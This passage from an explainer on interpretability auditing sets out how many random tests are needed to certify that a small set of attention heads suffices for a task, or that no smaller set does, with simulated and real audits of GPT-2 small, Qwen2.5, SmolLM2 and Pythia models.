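tests. At α = 5%, the numerator is 3.0. An auditor who knows nothing about the mechanism in advance can approach this minimum as α becomes very small.

If D* is zero, no number of tests is enough. For example, two networks might give the same answer to every prompt but have circuits of different sizes. An auditor who can only choose prompts and read answers can't certify the circuit size of either.

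For the claim that one particular set is above the threshold, the distance is

D* = μ × ln(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) × ln((1 − μ)/(1 − τ))

At a threshold of 90%, a set with a success rate of 95% has a D* of 0.0167 and needs at least 179 tests. A set with a success rate of 91% needs at least 5,200.

### Why small gaps cost so much

When the gap Δ between the success rate and the threshold is small, D* is close to Δ²/(2τ(1 − τ)), so the number of tests needed grows as 1/Δ². This follows from sampling error, because the observed success rate after n tests has a standard error of about √(τ(1 − τ)/n). Detecting a gap half as wide requires half the standard error, which takes four times as many tests.

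The best set of three heads in GPT-2 small has a success rate of 90.5%. He and colleagues simulated audits with the threshold at different distances below that rate:

| Gap to the threshold | Lower bound on tests | Median tests used |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 397 | 4,458 |
| 2 points | 1,441 | 11,080 |
| 1 point | 5,456 | 31,983 |
| 0.5 points | 21,194 | 98,648 |
| 0.25 points | 83,496 | 399,209 |

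The audits cost 5 to 11 times the lower bound, partly because the auditor didn't know in advance which set was the best.

Asiaee's formula for a fixed number of tests has the same inverse square. Estimating an average score to within ε with confidence 1 − δ takes ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) tests, so estimating a success rate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes 18,445. In Asiaee's experiments, intervals that adapt to how much the scores vary reduced the number of tests needed for certification by a factor of 10 to 30, but that number still grows with the inverse square of ε.

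### Existence takes one working set

The claim that at most three heads suffice is true if at least one set of up to three heads works, so the auditor needs only one such set, called a witness. The simulated audits of GPT-2 small had 470 candidate sets, and the certificate averages their scores. If the claim is false, none of the scores is expected to grow, so their average isn't either.

When only one set works, its score has to reach 470 × 20 = 9,400 before the average reaches 20. Since ln(9,400) is 9.1 and ln(20) is 3.0, including the other 469 candidates only about triples the evidence the auditor needs. Multiplying the scores would also give a valid certificate, but sets that don't work would lower the product. In the language models, multiplying took 5 to 143 times as many tests as averaging.

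Larger models have too many candidate sets to list. Some of the claims that He and colleagues audited cover about 10^26. In these audits, a search proposes sets one by one, and the sets get weights of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on in that order. The first set proposed needs a score of only 40 to be certified. Only tests made after a set is proposed count as evidence for it, so the search can use any method without making a false certificate more likely. If a poor search finds no working set, the audit ends without a certificate, but this doesn't show that no such set exists.

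### Absence takes every smaller set

To show that a three-head circuit is the smallest possible, the auditor has to rule out every single head and every pair. The lower bound on the cost is the sum of the costs for the individual sets:

ln(1/α) × Σ 1/D(S)

where D(S) is the information distance for ruling out set S alone.

Most sets are easy to rule out because they never work. A pair of heads with a success rate of at least 90% would fail on one random prompt pair up to 10% of the time, but on two in a row at most 1% of the time, so ruling out a pair takes two failures. A model with 336 heads has 56,280 pairs, and testing each one twice takes 112,560 tests, which is the number that two of the audits used.

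Across the models, ruling out all single heads took 672 to 2,560 tests. Ruling out all 56,280 to 165,600 pairs took about 110,000 to 330,000 tests. As in the audit of low-scoring components, testing so many sets needs no extra correction, because the auditor has to rule out every one.

The number of tests rises steeply with each head added to the circuit. The same 336 heads form about 6.3 million sets of three, so ruling them all out would take at least 12.5 million tests. Ruling out every pair of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B would take a minimum of about 210 billion.

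### Why a sample of sets can't prove absence

He and colleagues also studied five models with nearly the same architecture as GPT-2 small, trained in the same way from different random seeds. In each model, exactly one of the 10,296 pairs of heads suffices. An auditor who tested 1,000 random pairs would miss it 90% of the time. The auditor could then correctly report that fewer than about 0.3% of pairs suffice, but that would not rule out a single sufficient pair, which is only 0.01% of the total.

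As with the two interchangeable heads described earlier, the auditor would have to test 95% of all pairs to have a 95% chance of including the pair. If the auditor tests only a fixed part of the list, D* is zero. More prompts wouldn't help, because a network in which an untested pair works could give the same results on every tested pair.

Shrinking a known circuit doesn't prove that no smaller one exists. The usual method removes components one at a time for as long as the circuit still works. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a toy network in which this method can miss a smaller circuit. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its components output 1. Component 1 outputs the correct answer, and components 2 and 3 output identical copies of an irrelevant value, which cancel out. A circuit of all three works, but removing any one of them breaks it,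 so a search that reaches these three will stop, even though component 1 would be enough by itself.

Hadad and colleagues suggest using blocking sets, which can give a lower bound on circuit size without testing every smaller set. A blocking set is a group of components from which every working circuit must include at least one. If an auditor finds two blocking sets with no component in common, every working circuit needs at least two components. When adding components never breaks a working circuit, one check can identify a blocking set, because any group whose removal from the whole network stops the rest from working must be one. But attention heads can oppose each other, so adding a head may break a circuit. The experiments used small image classifiers, and the method relies on verification software that doesn't yet scale to the largest models.

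### Audits of seven language models

He and colleagues then audited seven models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, SmolLM2 and Granite families. The tasks were indirect-object identification, naming a country's capital and answering multiple-choice questions. Not every model did every task, so the audit covered 16 model-task combinations.

For each combination, they measured the effect of swapping each head alone on 256 prompt pairs and built up sets from the most influential heads. They estimated the success rates of the best sets on several thousand more prompt pairs. Before any live tests, they wrote down the claims, the candidate sets and the expected cost of each certificate. Each live test used a new random prompt pair.

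The audits certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 live tests per claim. All 220 certified sets were also above their thresholds on a separate sample of prompts. The three failures were claims at a threshold of 98% in the smallest model. For these claims, the most heavily tested sets had success rates of 98.0% to 98.1%, too close to the threshold for 200,000 tests per claim to establish a difference. The predicted test counts were good, with 89% of the certificates falling inside a range meant to contain 80%.

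The table shows five of the combinations at the 90% threshold.

| Model and task | Success rate of certified set | Tests for existence | Tests to rule out all pairs | Certified circuit size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, capitals | 97.3% | 100 | 114,148 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, capitals | 97.4% | 132 | not needed | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, capitals | 98.3% | 100 | 331,456 | 3 |
| SmolLM2 360M, capitals | 90.7% | 14,093 | 230,944 | 3 to 5 |
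| Qwen2.5 7B, indirect object | 93.8% | 777 | not attempted | 2 to 7 |

In the 0.5B model, showing that no pair suffices took over 1,000 times as many tests as showing that some set of three does. The exact circuit size is known in only six of the 16 combinations. Each exact size depends on two or three certificates, so its chance of error could be as high as 10% or 15%.

The existence certificates used about 335,000 live tests in total. Finding and comparing the candidates took another eight million interventions, which covered every head in every model. The guarantee comes from testing the heads found by this search on randomly sampled prompts.

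The method also works beyond heads. In the five models that refuse most harmful requests, He and colleagues used it to certify that these refusals depend on a single direction in the residual stream.

### Reading a claim off 100 prompts

Researchers usually estimate a circuit's success rate on a batch of prompts and treat the estimate as the true rate. He and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small and the five similar models, using claims that were false by half a percentage point. The estimates supported the false claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. In 3,600 audits, the certificate did not confirm any of these claims or any that were false by two percentage points.

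An error rate of 38% is about what random sampling would produce. A set with a success rate of 89.5% doesn't meet a 90% threshold, but it will succeed on more than 90 of 100 random prompts about 39% of the time. The standard error with 100 prompts is about three percentage points, six times the gap between 89.5% and 90%.

Choosing the best of several candidates can make this worse. A larger test used 855 false claims about another model, Pythia-160m. The success rates from the search itself, based on 256 prompt pairs, supported 151 of them. These false claims were certified in only 0.1% of audits.

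### Ten training runs of one model

Pythia-160m has 144 heads, like GPT-2 small. Its original training run is public, as are nine more with different random seeds. At the end of training, all ten models chose the right name in indirect-object identification on 91% to 99% of prompts, but they used different numbers of heads to do it. The table shows four of the models.

| Training run | Accuracy | Smallest set found | Success rate of best single head |
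|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2 | 99.1% | 1 head | 99.4% |
| Seed 1 | 98.1% | 2 heads | 86.5% |
| Seed 5 | 98.4% | 3 heads | 23.6% |
| Original | 97.0% | 5 heads | 28.9% |

Of the ten runs, the circuit had one head in two, two heads in four and three heads in three. In the original run, He and colleagues showed that no pair of heads suffices, but they didn't rule out every set of three or four. Prevalence can therefore differ between training runs of one model as well as between different models.

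The circuit also changed during training. In the original run, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 to the final step, 143,000. Over the same period, the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%, and the smallest set found changed size twelve times, ranging from one to five heads.

He and colleagues compared 161 pairs of successive checkpoints whose accuracy differed by less than two points. At the 90% threshold, the size of the smallest set found changed in 66 pairs, the set itself changed in 83, and the head with the largest average effect changed in 21. The most influential head is therefore a fairly good guide to where to look in the next checkpoint, unlike the exact circuit.

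An auditor shouldn't carry a certificate over to a retrained model, even if its accuracy hasn't changed. Fine-tuning may alter a circuit less than training from a new seed does, but the changes between checkpoints show that unchanged accuracy doesn't guarantee an unchanged circuit. The old circuit is still a useful first candidate in a new audit, and if it still works well, confirming this could take only about a hundred tests. Rechecking a claim that no small circuit exists can't be shortened this way, because any of the smaller sets might have started to work.

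Auditors of many models also have to plan for a few claims that take a great deal of effort to certify. Among 1,199 true claims about the Pythia checkpoints, the most demanding 1% accounted for 54% of the total minimum effort. Because of the inverse-square relationship, quadrupling the effort allowed for each claim can at best roughly halve the share that remains unresolved.

### What a certificate leaves open

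A certificate applies only to the kind of prompts the auditor sampled. The prompts for indirect-object identification came from twelve templates, and those for capitals from six. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found that different templates for the same task tend to activate different circuits. They argue that it may be hard to find one circuit that explains a task people can phrase in countless ways. If so, a set of heads with a valid certificate for one phrasing could fail on another.

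Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) report in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that a circuit search can produce very different circuits after small changes to the input data or its settings. A certificate guards against accepting a set of components that doesn't work, but it doesn't show that no other set would work.

A circuit that matches the full network well on average can still fail on particular inputs. Hadad and colleagues used sampled images to search for circuits in four image classifiers, then checked whether each circuit stayed close to the full network for every small change to those images. Only 10% to 47% of the circuits did. When they required this during the search, every circuit passed and was only slightly larger, but a search on one set of images took about 50 minutes instead of a quarter of a second.

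The number of heads needed also depends on the threshold. Naming capitals in Qwen2.5 1.5B takes one head at a threshold of 50% and two at 90%.

The definition of success is fairly lenient, because the model only has to prefer one given answer to another. In SmolLM2 1.7B, the correct letter beat its alternative on 98% of multiple-choice prompts but was the model's most likely next token on only 7%. The swaps affect only attention heads at the last token, so a certificate that no small circuit exists doesn't cover MLPs or heads at earlier tokens.

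The smallest sufficient set can leave out relevant components. In GPT-2 small, the three heads in the set help the name-copying heads avoid the repeated name. The name-copying heads clearly take part too, but none of them is in the set. A random sample of 30 heads has a 51% chance of including at least one of the three, but a higher chance of including some head that contributes to the behaviour.

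Like the group tests, certificates require prompts that bring out the behaviour and a way to score the result, because without both there is no success rate to certify.
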